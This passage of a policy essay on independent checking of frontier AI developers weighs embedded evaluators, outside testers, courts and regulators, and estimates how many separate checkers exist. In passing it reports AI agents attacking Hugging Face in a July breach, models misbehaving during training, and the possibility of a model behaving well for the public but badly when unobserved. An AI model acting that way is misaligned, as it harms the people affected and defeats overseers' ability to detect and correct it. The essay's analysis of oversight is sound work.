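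The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several companies signed in September 2026, leaves nearly all these decisions to the companies. They voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its four pilots towards this pledge. A company can easily keep such a pledge if it also decides what the auditor may see. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles that OpenAI published a week before the signing, which include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the company's safety claims were wrong.

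Courts and regulators can demand documents from developers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of several AI companies. Neither action is a routine check, and lawsuits usually come after the damage is done. But a court can penalize a developer for withholding records, while an embedded evaluator can only mention it in a report.

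### A few insiders or many outsiders

Much of the evidence can't be public. Anthropic argues that some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so a few trusted checkers should read it and share their conclusions. The July breach supports this argument. Outsiders could see that somebody had attacked Hugging Face, but nobody could have worked out why the agents did it without their transcripts. Most of the people who can interpret such records already work for developers, so too few independent ones are left to staff dozens of teams.

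A team with access to several companies can also compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a public one covering all of them. An outsider with an ordinary account could not make that comparison. However, METR could disclose only the non-public facts that the participants approved. It plans to repeat the exercise regularly instead of waiting for each new model.

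However, a small team can read only a small part of what a developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He sells security services, so he has an interest in larger audits, but the figure of seven seconds per message in the July investigation also supports his claim. The usual remedy is to use AI to read the rest. If every team uses the same AI model, they will tend to miss the same things, just as programs written by one model tend to fail together. If they use the developer's own model, the developer has in effect supplied part of the checker.

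Many outsiders also bring doubts that insiders may not share. Nobody selects them, so a developer can't leave out its critics. They can test released models in languages and situations that a small team wouldn't think of, and they have no special access that a developer could take away. But they see only the released product. A model may behave well for the public and badly in training, and the worst behaviour in July came from a model that the public couldn't use.

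Both groups are needed because they do different jobs. A few insiders can check evidence that must stay inside the company. Many outsiders can check the released model, and can also check the insiders if the insiders publish the terms they worked under. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain its limits publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Von Arx and other critics could object to the OpenAI pilots in detail because Apollo and Transluce had published what the two evaluators could not do. Transluce adds that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight.

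Outsiders could do more if developers published hashes of their internal records as they made them. As with data-centre traffic, a checker, perhaps one appointed by a court, could later tell whether anyone had rewritten the records, though not whether they were complete.

### How many separate checkers exist

The first table lists ten checkers, but any one question about AI has fewer than ten separate ones, and the number varies by question.

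| Question | Who can check it | Rough number of separate checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Does a released model misbehave in ordinary use? | anyone with an account | many |
| Does an unreleased model have dangerous skills? | the two government institutes, METR, Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio | about four |
| Did a model misbehave while OpenAI trained it? | METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire | about two |
| Did a model misbehave while Anthropic trained it? | METR, and later perhaps Faculty | about one |
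| Has the developer shown its checkers everything? | courts and regulators | none among the ten |

The estimate of four independent checkers for dangerous skills comes from grouping the checkers by who funds them: the British government, the American government, donors, or paying clients. Four may be too low, because checkers in the same group may still make different mistakes. It may also be too high for any single skill, since SecureBio tests knowledge of biology and Irregular tests hacking.

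At OpenAI, Goodfire works mainly for the company's own researchers, so it isn't a checker for the public. Transluce reviews tests that OpenAI has already designed. Only METR and Apollo will look directly for misbehaviour in training, and they will study partly different evidence. In the investigation of the July breach, METR and Redwood count as one checker, because Redwood's researcher worked with METR as a contractor and the two organisations produced a single report. The only other checker was OpenAI itself.

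The estimates also assume that the developer hands over the decisive evidence. Suppose three checkers inside a company work independently, and each would miss a serious problem 30% of the time even with the relevant records. If there is a 10% chance that the company withholds those records from all three, on purpose or by mistake, they would all miss the problem 12.4% of the time, which makes them worth about 1.7 independent checkers. Someone who thinks that chance is 30% would count them as slightly less than one.

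Adding a fourth checker under the same terms would reduce the chance of missing the problem from 12.4% to 10.7%. An equally fallible fourth checker who could obtain the records without the company's consent would reduce it to 3.7%. The Commission's experts are the closest to such a checker among public bodies that do routine checks, and a court is the closest after something has gone wrong.
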